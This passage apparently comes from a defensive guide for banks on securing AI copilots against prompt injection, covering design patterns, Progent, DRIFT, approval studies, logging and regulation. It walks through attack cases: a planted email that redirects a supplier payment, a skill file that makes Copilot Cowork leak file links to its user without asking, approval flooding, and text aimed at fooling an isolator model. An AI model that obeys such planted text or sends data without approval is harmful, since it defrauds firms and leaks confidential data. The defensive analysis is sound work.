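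The research summariser complies most easily. Meta's equivalent runs in a sealed browser without saved logins, so a deceived copilot can mislead the analyst but has little to leak except her own question. If she asks what Tarn Foods would be worth at €14.50 a share, the copilot may reveal the secret in a search query. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, so the copilot could collect public material first, then lose its outside connection before it opens the bank's own research.

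The inbox assistant starts with all three properties, since it reads untrusted email, has access to private data and can send messages. Meta suggests that such an assistant could read email only from trustworthy senders, but a bank would then miss messages from new clients, and an attacker using a trusted sender's stolen mailbox would still get through. Without access to private data, the assistant would be useless for an inbox. The remaining option is to restrict sending, although drafts and recipient lists could still cause harm.

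The payments assistant needs all three. A firm could have one session read the email thread and a fresh session make the payment, which the rule seems to permit, but an account number carried over from the thread is no more trustworthy than before. An empty context window removes planted instructions but not false values, so the payment still needs a check against the supplier record.

Security specialists had wanted a firm boundary like this. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed it, complaining that only months earlier AI companies and app developers had claimed that prompt injection could be fixed. Willison, however, posting as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Such an agent can do harm without private data. For example, a copilot that reads the news and publishes market commentary could put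 a false claim about Tarn Foods on the bank's website. Willison added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

One of the rule's authors called the objection valid and said the team had made the diagram clearer. The author described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the most severe results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes". A bank may disagree, because its customers and traders act on what they read.

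### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building narrower agents for particular applications, all designed so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build such agents.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
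|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
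| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles only placeholders | Falsify the value behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

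The action selector suits a bank's customer app. When a customer asks for recent transactions, the model chooses the action "show transactions", and conventional software displays the list. With this design, the attacker's text at bunq would have appeared as the description of a two-cent payment rather than in the assistant's own words. But customers could not discuss the results with the assistant, which is much of its appeal.

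Map-reduce suits an accounts department. In the paper's example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to accounting. An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a false invoice.

Context minimisation protects against attacks by the user, which many of FinVault's tests involve. If a customer asks for a loan quote and adds an instruction to offer a lower rate, the software turns the request into a database query and deletes the message. The model then writes the answer using only the query's result.

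Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies but do not measure security or utility. They advise combining several patterns because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every use.

### Progent's rules for each task

A fixed set of permissions has to be loose enough for every task the copilot might do, so it is looser than most tasks require. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write a separate policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that allow or forbid particular calls. For the Marlow Print request, the rules might be:

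- allow *search_email* when sender = Marlow Print's address
- allow *pay* when payee = "Marlow Print"

Ordinary code checks each tool call against these rules, applying any prohibitions first, and blocks every call that no rule allows. The copilot is told why a call was blocked so it can try another way to finish the task.

The model may propose changes to the policy as the copilot learns more, but by then it may have read planted text. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the new policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, then

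A(P′) ⊆ A(P) → apply the new policy automatically

A(P′) ⊄ A(P) → ask for approval

Planted text therefore can't give the copilot new powers unless somebody approves them. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and kept utility roughly level. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that promote a hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop them. In this test, the software approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote the policies and doesn't measure the value of approval. When a human reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would reject any malicious address, whereas the whole difficulty in the Marlow Print case is recognising the malicious account number.

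The example rules above have the same problem. They don't restrict the account number because the analyst's request doesn't contain one, so they allow a payment to the attacker's account. A firm can fix this with Progent's generic policies, which apply to every task and take priority over the task's own rules. One could forbid payments to any account that isn't in the supplier record.

The firm should write generic rules in Progent to forbid calls, because Progent executes any call that a generic rule allows without consulting the task's policy. For example, a generic rule that allowed payments to all known suppliers would let a deceived copilot pay them during a task that only required it to summarise email.

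*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it has no effect on false answers.

### DRIFT's expected sequence of actions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, restrict the order of the copilot's calls as well. Before the copilot reads any outside text, a planning model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of the inputs each call should have. If the copilot departs from the sequence, a second model, the validator, classifies the unexpected call:

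- Read calls only look something up, and DRIFT allows them.
- Write calls create, change or delete data. The validator allows them if they fit the user's request.
- Execute calls affect third parties, for instance by sending an email, and have to pass the same test.

DRIFT prompts the user about any call that fails the test. A third component, the isolator, strips tool results of instructions that conflict with the user's request.

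Li, Liu and colleagues added these components one at a time to a copilot running on GPT-4o-mini and tested each version on AgentDojo:

| Version | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

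The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the copilot no longer completed about a third of the clean tasks it had completed before. Adding the validator let it complete most of those tasks again, but more attacks succeeded because exceptions to the plan now depended on a language model's output. The isolator then removed many of the planted instructions.

Banking was the weakest of the four suites, with 4.9% of attacks succeeding against the full system. That rose to 7.6% when the attacker also planted text telling the isolator that there was nothing to remove. DRIFT used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended copilot, which raises the cost of each task.

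The assumption that reading is harmless holds better in AgentDojo than in a bank. If the user asks for an email to a client, a deceived copilot could use an unplanned read call to open the Tarn Foods memo, then put the price in the planned email.

### When the next step depends on a document

Shi and colleagues describe a task that no policy written in advance can handle. A user asks an agent to carry out the actions in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The request shows only that the agent must find this email. The actions listed there are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

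The user's request doesn't mention posting on Slack, which the task requires, or forwarding the inbox, which is the attack. The agent gets both instructions from an email. A policy that allows only actions mentioned in the request blocks the Slack message, so the task fails. If the policy accepts new actions from any email, the attack succeeds.

DRIFT's results show this effect. With a fixed plan, the success rate fell sharply once a task required three or more tool calls, while the version with a validator remained stable. AgentDyn's longer tasks are even harder for a fixed policy. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks as fully specified by the user. Of the others, some leave a parameter unspecified and 12 leave open which action to take. A policy based on the request alone can be both strict and complete only for the 18 fully specified tasks. This helps explain why DRIFT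 and Progent completed so few AgentDyn tasks in the ROPE comparison. Ma and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to restrictions that come only from the initial request, and warn that looser restrictions would expose the agent to planted text again.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email assistants. They think it very unlikely that the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should depend on untrusted text, so a sufficiently flexible plan would make the assistant little less useful. This is true of many office requests. To answer a client's question about a fee, a copilot reads the email, searches the files and writes a reply, whatever the question is. But if an analyst asks her copilot to "sort out Marlow Print's query", the copilot has to read the email to find out what to do, which may be to send a copy of an invoice, correct an address or pay a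 bill that the firm missed.

For requests of this kind, the firm can end the first task once the copilot has finished reading. The copilot reports what Marlow Print wants, the analyst types a new request, and the software writes a new policy from that request. Planted text can still distort the report, but it can't directly trigger an action. The extra step takes the analyst a few seconds, which is reasonable for payments but would be irritating for routine email.

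### What administrators can restrict

A bank that uses a vendor's copilot can't add Progent or DRIFT to the software, so it depends on the settings the vendor offers. One such setting is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which combines several restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it deterministic and says that administrators of Enterprise workspaces can enable it by creating a new role. A bank could therefore apply Lockdown Mode only to its deal team.

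OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting meant to stop the last stage of data theft. The setting limits live web browsing and other outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't keep planted instructions out of the text ChatGPT reads, so instructions in an uploaded file or a cached web page can still make an answer wrong.

Lockdown Mode's effect on connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, depends on the type of account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that on personal and self-serve business accounts, the mode allows connectors that use synced data but blocks live access and write actions. In a workspace that an organisation manages, the administrator's settings determine which apps and actions each role can use. Data may therefore still get out if a bank turns on Lockdown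 Mode but leaves a connector able to send email. OpenAI recommends that administrators review this risk for every app and action before enabling it.

OpenAI separates app access, which determines who can use a connected app, from app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks before using it. Removing access is the stronger control because it doesn't depend on anyone reading an approval prompt carefully.

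The Microsoft 365 Copilot settings that exclude sites, labelled files and outside email restrict what the copilot reads, so a bank has to review separately what Copilot and its agents can do. The same applies to the connectors for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. For each connector, the administrator should check whether they can turn off write actions but keep read access, whether the setting can differ by role, and whether actions the vendor adds later are on by default.

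The administrator should also check what each setting covers. For example, Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a bank whose analysts use Codex has to restrict that access separately.

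## Human approval of payments, messages and other actions

Several of the controls described so far refer some decisions to a person. PRUDENTIA requests approval when an action breaks its policy, and Progent does so before it widens a copilot's permissions. The reviewer may be the last person able to stop a wrong payment, but can do so only if the request shows what is wrong.

### What an approval request has to show

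Suppose the copilot asks the payments analyst, "Pay Marlow Print €48,200?" She will agree, because she asked for exactly that. The request leaves out the account number, which is the only wrong value. Adding the number helps little on its own, since hardly anyone knows a supplier's account number by heart. She needs to see where each value came from:

| Item | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Release a payment (hard to reverse) | The tool call |
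| Payee | Marlow Print | The analyst's request |
| Amount | €48,200 | Invoice from Marlow Print's verified domain |
| Account number | Ends in 4417 | Tuesday's email; the supplier record has a number ending in 9032 |
| Data leaving the firm | Invoice number | The same invoice |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do, suggests telling the approver whether an action can be undone. An analyst can approve a draft quickly because she can delete it later, but a payment deserves more time because it may be hard to undo.

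When a person is asked to approve a message, the hardest thing to show them is what data will leave the firm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

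Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
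| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the reviewer learns from the statement in the last version that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. She still has to judge whether that breaks her instructions.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The combined statement had an adjusted advantage of 7.9 percentage points over the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from −3.8 to 19.7 points, so it is uncertain whether the statement helped. Volunteers using even the best version approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They met far more unsafe requests than an analyst would, which probably kept them alert.

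### Why the software has to write the request

If the model writes the approval request, planted text can distort both the action and its description, and the analyst may approve something other than what she reads. Ordinary code should therefore build the request from the tool call and use its own records to show where the details came from.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers of an agent's actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how many attacks an analyst would catch.

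*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate web pages. Its software determines what a form will submit without using the label on the button.

A person's approval must apply only to the action shown on the screen. European payment rules already require this for remote payments by tying the customer's approval code to the amount and payee she sees, so a change to either makes the code invalid. Many AI agents have no equivalent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and its tools. In four of the eight where they could check this, the action could change between approval and execution.

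A "yes" typed into the chat is weak evidence of the user's approval, because a compromised agent may be able to type it. Kodathala and colleagues' system sends the request to the user's phone, which signs the exact action. In their tests, the phone did no better than a confirmation window displayed by trusted software on the agent's computer. The phone should help more if an attacker controls that computer.

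### A second approver and a phone call

Finance used dual approval long before copilots. One employee prepares a payment and another releases it, and the payment system blocks the payment unless both have acted. This protects against both dishonest and careless employees. When an analyst requests a payment through a copilot, the analyst counts as the first person, and the copilot should not count as the second.

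The second approver has to look at something other than the copilot's summary. If both approvers see the same account number from the same email thread, they can easily make the same mistake. The second approver should work in the payment system, with the supplier record open, and the copilot should not have permission to release anything there. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks in Microsoft 365, similarly excludes "financial transactions that bypass approval processes" from the agent's intended uses.

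A call-back is a better check on changed bank details than approval. Someone at the firm phones the supplier on a number the firm already had and asks about the change. The call brings in information from outside the email thread, whereas an approver can only judge whether the payment looks right.

Suppose Marlow Print really has changed banks. It emails the new account number from its usual mailbox, the copilot proposes a payment to that account, and the origin check blocks the payment because the number isn't in the supplier record. The software then opens a change request and sends it to one of the analyst's colleagues, who maintains supplier records.

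1. The colleague takes Marlow Print's phone number from the supplier record. She doesn't use the number in the email signature or ask the copilot to find one, since an attacker could have supplied either.
2. She asks Marlow Print's bookkeeper to read out the new account number. If she read it out herself and asked for confirmation, a busy bookkeeper might just say yes.
3. She enters the number, and a second employee approves the change to the record.
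4. The analyst repeats her request. The number now comes from the supplier record, so the check lets the €48,200 through.

If an attacker had sent the email from Marlow Print's stolen mailbox, the bookkeeper would have said that nothing had changed. The firm would have kept its money, and Marlow Print would have learned that somebody was using its mailbox.

The call takes perhaps ten minutes and may delay the payment by a day. It can fail if the phone number on file is out of date, or if the attacker changed it a few weeks earlier, so changes to contact details need a check too. An incoming call from "Marlow Print accounts" is not proof, because anyone can make one. A new supplier has no number on file, so the firm has to find one in an independent source, such as an official company register.

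### How approval weakens with repetition

Claude Code, a coding assistant, asks for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests in everyday use. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

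There are reasons to discount these results. Anthropic was making the case for a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. A clerk releasing her employer's money may read requests more carefully. The decline over a session could also be partly due to people who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth request sooner.

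The results do agree with other evidence. Hossain and colleagues cite older studies in which few people read or understood phone apps' permission screens, and people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative.

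Some assistants offer to stop asking for approval of an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to stop asking.

An attacker can also tire approvers deliberately by having a compromised agent send request after request. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven runtimes, none of which limited such floods within a run. Their own system does limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

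A second approver who is equally tired adds less than one might hope. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed. A payments team can't copy this arrangement unchanged, because a thief's account number doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete a database does. The origin check is the equivalent safeguard for payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

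Claude Code users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the assistant proposed. Many of these rejections probably reflected preferences, not safety concerns, but they suggest that people do read a request that describes the whole task. A firm could have its copilot ask for approval of the plan once and not for each routine step. The account number would still need a separate check, because the copilot doesn't know it until it has opened the email thread.

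### Messages that Copilot Cowork sent without asking

Microsoft calls action approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism. Before Cowork sends an email or posts in Teams, a dialog shows a preview and, for riskier actions, a risk level. Microsoft says that Cowork "doesn't execute sensitive actions without your explicit consent."

The security company PromptArmor found an exception in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which Willison (2026) summarised on 26 May. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork sent emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking, and users had no setting to change this. When the user opened a message, an external image in it loaded and leaked links that anyone could use to download the user's files. Microsoft may have considered such messages harmless because the recipient already has access to everything in them.

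The planted text was in a skill, a file of reusable instructions that the user had found online and uploaded. The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork's activity log didn't show the harmful part of the message, so a user who checked the log would have missed it. PromptArmor adds that scheduled tasks increase the risk, because they can run while nobody is watching.

PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, and five trials are few, but the gap is easy to understand. Whoever decided which actions needed approval seems to have considered who would receive the message but not what would happen when it was opened. Blocking outside images in anything Cowork writes would stop this leak without an extra approval prompt. PromptArmor suggests blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites as a workaround, but this also prevents staff from opening those files in Word or Excel.

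PromptArmor presented the finding as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and Microsoft appears not to have published a response. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, that flaw was reported on 24 June 2026 and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August.

Users can also switch off many approvals. Microsoft's dialog offers "Don't ask again", which covers similar actions for the rest of the conversation, and "Approve All" when several requests are waiting. The choice can last longer for connectors to outside services. According to *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026), tools that create, change or delete data need approval by default, but a user can set each one to "Always allow". The setting returns to "Needs approval" if the publisher changes the tool.

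PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises firms to prohibit "Don't ask again" for sending, posting and changing files. Heil found no documented administrator setting that requires approval or disables "Always allow", so for connectors a firm may have to rely on telling staff not to use that option. A dependable limit has to be set in the connected system. If an analyst's account can prepare payments but not release them, Cowork can't release them through that account, even if the analyst has clicked "Always allow".

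### Choosing which actions need approval

Suppose a payments team's copilot proposes 400 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds with the shortest request and 33 with the combined statement, so 30 seconds is realistic for a request worth reading. If the team reviews everything, it spends

400 × 30 s = 12,000 s = 3 hours 20 minutes

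If the software asks only about new payees and outside recipients, and these make up 5% of actions, the team spends

20 × 30 s = 600 s = 10 minutes

The second policy lets 380 actions a day go ahead without review. These could include paying an inflated invoice from a regular supplier, paying the same invoice twice, or sending an internal email that leaks the Tarn Foods bid. The messages that Cowork sent to its own user would also go unreviewed. An attacker who learns the rule can choose actions that it exempts.

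Reviewing everything may still catch fewer attacks. Suppose one person handles all 400 requests and her attention declines as it did in Anthropic's experiment. If she catches 17% of attacks in the first 50 requests and 5% in the other 350, her average is

(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) ÷ 400 ≈ 6.5%

With only 20 requests, she would catch 17% of the attacks among them and none elsewhere. If *s* is the share of attacks that involve a new payee or an outside recipient, asking less often catches more when

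17% × *s* > 6.5%, or *s* > 38%

Redirected payments and emails to an attacker both fall into that group, so *s* could well be above 38%. However, the catch rates come from coding, and the advantage shrinks if the team shares the work. Ten analysts with 40 requests apiece would each spend 20 minutes a day on them and might never reach the point where attention was worst.

The team can recover some of the protection that the narrower rule gives up by adding triggers for review, such as an amount well above the supplier's usual invoice or a message that draws on a labelled file. If these raise the share of reviewed actions from 5% to 8%, the daily review takes 16 minutes. A prompt that catches 17% of attacks is still a poor safeguard for a new account number, so the team can also verify each one by phone. If two of the day's requests involve a new account number, two ten-minute calls bring the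 total to 36 minutes, far less than approving all 400 actions would take.

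## Logs, supervision and financial regulators' expectations

Human approvers miss some attacks and never see most of what a copilot does. When something goes wrong, the firm depends on its log of what the copilot read and did to find the cause and any other victims. Financial regulators also ask about these logs, but only some of their requests are binding.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose the attacker's email fooled both the copilot and the approver, and the firm paid €48,200 to the wrong account. Three weeks later Marlow Print's bookkeeper phones to ask why nobody has paid the invoice. The payment system shows that the analyst's copilot paid a certain account, but not why. An investigator needs these records:

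| Record | In the Marlow Print case | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The analyst's exact words, with the time | Whether she supplied the account number |
| Retrieved items | Each email and attachment, with its version, sender and authentication result | Where the number came from |
| Model and settings | The model version, standing instructions and available tools | Whether anything had changed shortly before |
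| Tool calls | The payee, amount and account number, and the payment system's reply | What the copilot did |
| Control decisions | The result of every detector, filter and origin check | Which controls let the payment through |
| Approval | The details on the approver's screen, and who approved them | Whether the approver could have noticed |
| Answer | The text and links that the analyst saw | What she believed had happened |

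The investigator starts with the payment and works backwards. The tool call contains the thief's account number, and a search of the retrieved items finds it in Tuesday's email. That email came from Marlow Print's real domain and passed authentication, so somebody has probably taken over the supplier's mailbox. She then searches the whole log for the same account number and for other emails from that mailbox, which may reveal that a second analyst's copilot is about to pay the same thief. This works only if every system involved records the same task number and their clocks agree.

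The log should record every control decision, including those where the control found nothing wrong. If it contains only blocked items, an investigator can't tell whether the detector scanned an email and passed it or never scanned it.

Rerunning the request can't replace these records, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and the vendor may have changed the model since. FINRA (2025), which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in its annual oversight report for 2026 that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

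### Making the log trustworthy

Conventional software should write the log, and the copilot should not have permission to edit it. PromptArmor found that Copilot Cowork's activity log left out the harmful part of a message, so a financial firm also has to check that its log records everything the copilot sent.

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* recommends recording an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can give an investigator leads, but the tool call and the retrieved items are better evidence because the model generated the reasoning, possibly under the influence of the planted email.

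An insider, or an attacker who gets into the log, may try to change it. The software can make changes detectable by calculating a fingerprint for each record that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(record n, fingerprint(n − 1))

A hash is a calculation whose result, or fingerprint, changes completely if its input changes at all. If somebody alters the record of the Marlow Print payment, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the firm should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. The method can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

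A firm can find omissions in its logs by rehearsing an investigation. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes that organisations take one real outcome that AI influenced and try to reconstruct it quickly from their records. The records should show what the system received and produced, who reviewed the result, what changed afterwards and which version was running. A bank could pick a payment at random each month and ask somebody who didn't build the copilot to reconstruct it. If that person can't find out which email supplied an account number, the bank can fix the log before a real investigation.

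### Spotting unusual reading and sending

Monitoring software continuously checks the log for unusual tasks. If a payments copilot usually opens a dozen documents per task and suddenly opens 400, it may be following planted instructions to collect data. Other warning signs are a first message to an outside address, use of a tool the user's request didn't require, and activity outside the user's working hours.

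A single sign produces too many alarms. Suppose 5,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, and the software flags the 0.1% of tasks that read the most files. It will raise 100 alarms a day even if nobody attacks. If 2% of tasks also send something outside, and the two are unrelated in ordinary work, requiring both signs leaves

100,000 × 0.1% × 2% = 2 false alarms a day

An attack that collects files and sends them out would still show both signs. But stealing the Tarn Foods price takes only one memo and one short message, so a rule based on volume would miss it. The software should flag any task that reads a deal file and then contacts an outside address, however little it reads or sends. An attacker may get around this rule by having the copilot save the price in a draft and send it during a later task, so the software has to track the draft too.

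For payments, the first use of an account number is a more useful warning sign than volume. FINRA lists a similar practice for detecting stolen customer accounts: reviewing wire requests to third parties the customer hasn't paid before. It also mentions scanning outbound email and attachments for confidential data.

Monitoring usually detects an attack after the copilot has acted, so its value depends on how fast the firm reacts. With the daily limit from the earlier example, noticing a fraud a day sooner saves up to €150,000. An alarm can also suspend the copilot's right to send or pay until somebody has checked the alert. The delay would be a nuisance with a research assistant, but a payments team can usually wait an hour.

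### The log as a store of secrets

If each of those 100,000 daily requests leaves 200 kilobytes of text, the log grows by 20 gigabytes a day, or about 5 terabytes in a year of 250 working days, which is cheap to store. The sensitivity of the text is a harder problem. A full log of the Tarn Foods case would hold the memo, the price and the research analyst's question. Any technician with access to it could learn about the bid, even with an information barrier around the deal team's own folder. The logged copy of the memo may also have no sensitivity label, and it will remain after the deal team deletes the original.

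In 2025 an intruder got into email accounts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. The emails contained highly sensitive information about the banks' financial condition. In July 2026 the OCC and two other agencies agreed that examiners may read particularly sensitive material on a bank's own systems and need not always take copies. A bank could propose the same arrangement for its copilot logs.

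The log can also store less text. For a document in SharePoint, it can record the file's identity, version and fingerprint, and leave the text where the original permissions protect it. This works only if the document store keeps old versions for as long as the log is kept. A web page may change or disappear within days, so the log needs its own copy.

Account numbers need different treatment, because removing them would also remove the evidence. The software can replace each one with a fingerprint calculated with a secret key. An investigator who has a fraudster's account number can then search the log for every payment to it, but somebody who steals the log without the key can't recover the numbers. A fingerprint calculated without a key would be weaker, since whoever stole the log could calculate the fingerprints of all likely account numbers and compare them with those in the log.

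The log also preserves the instructions an attacker planted, so an AI assistant that summarises the incident for the security team will read them. That assistant should have no tools that can send or change anything.

### Duties that apply with or without AI

Several binding rules cover copilots without mentioning them. The most urgent are those with reporting deadlines:

| Rule | Applies to | Deadline |
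|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | Banks | Tell the regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred |
| SEC Regulation S-P | US brokers, investment advisers and funds | Tell affected customers within 30 days of learning of a breach |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Most EU financial firms | Tell the regulator within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it |
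| Singapore's technology risk notice | Banks | Tell the regulator within an hour of discovering a serious incident |

*Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the American 36-hour rule with the regulators' own unenforceable promise to tell banks about breaches at the agencies within 72 hours.

The false Marlow Print payment alone is unlikely to trigger the bank incident rule, which covers incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's operations. A leak of customer data is more likely to require the firm to notify people, and a good log can limit how many. Under the amended Regulation S-P, a firm that can't tell whose sensitive information an intruder obtained generally has to notify everyone whose information was in the affected system. Suppose a planted email made a broker's copilot with access to 30,000 customers' records leak an answer. If the log proves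 that the copilot retrieved only 12 of those records, the firm can notify just those 12 customers. The amendments have applied to larger firms since December 2025 and to smaller ones since June 2026.

Recordkeeping rules determine how long a firm must keep some of the log. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years, in a form that prevents alteration or preserves a full history of changes. An email that a copilot sends to a client is a business communication. Whether a prompt or a discarded draft counts is less clear, so a broker should settle this with its lawyers before setting the log to delete anything. FINRA says that its rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and it names supervision and recordkeeping among the areas affected.

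The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to manage the risks of all their IT, test their systems and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. Its detailed standards require firms to decide which events to log and to protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. A European bank therefore needs secure logs of its copilot's activity, whether or not any AI law requires them.

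The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. In finance these include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so the requirement would not normally apply to a copilot that pays invoices. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, SEC examiners will look at data loss prevention, access controls and firms' procedures for responding to breaches under Regulation S-P. They will also check whether firms' use of AI matches what they have told investors.

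### FINRA's report and the Treasury-backed framework

In its section on AI agents, FINRA's report warns that agents may act beyond the user's authority, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to track its actions, and how to limit what it can do.

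These four suggestions closely match the controls in this area, but FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements, so a broker doesn't break a rule merely by ignoring the suggestion to log an agent's actions. However, FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding and requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. A broker that can't find out what its agent did would have trouble showing that it supervised the agent.

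Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 FINRA again described agents' behaviour as hard to reconstruct, which complicates reviews after an incident. FINRA published its latest annual report on 9 December 2025, according to Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* (2026), so the next is due around December 2026.

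Firms that want a longer checklist can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026, developed by a partnership between the US Treasury and the industry. Its 230 control objectives are voluntary. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) describes the framework as an adaptation of the general AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A control objective describes a result, such as preventing unauthorised access, so the firm still has to choose the control and test it against planted text.

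### The gap in US model risk guidance

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on the risk that American banks' quantitative models, such as those that estimate loan losses, are wrong or that staff misuse them. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

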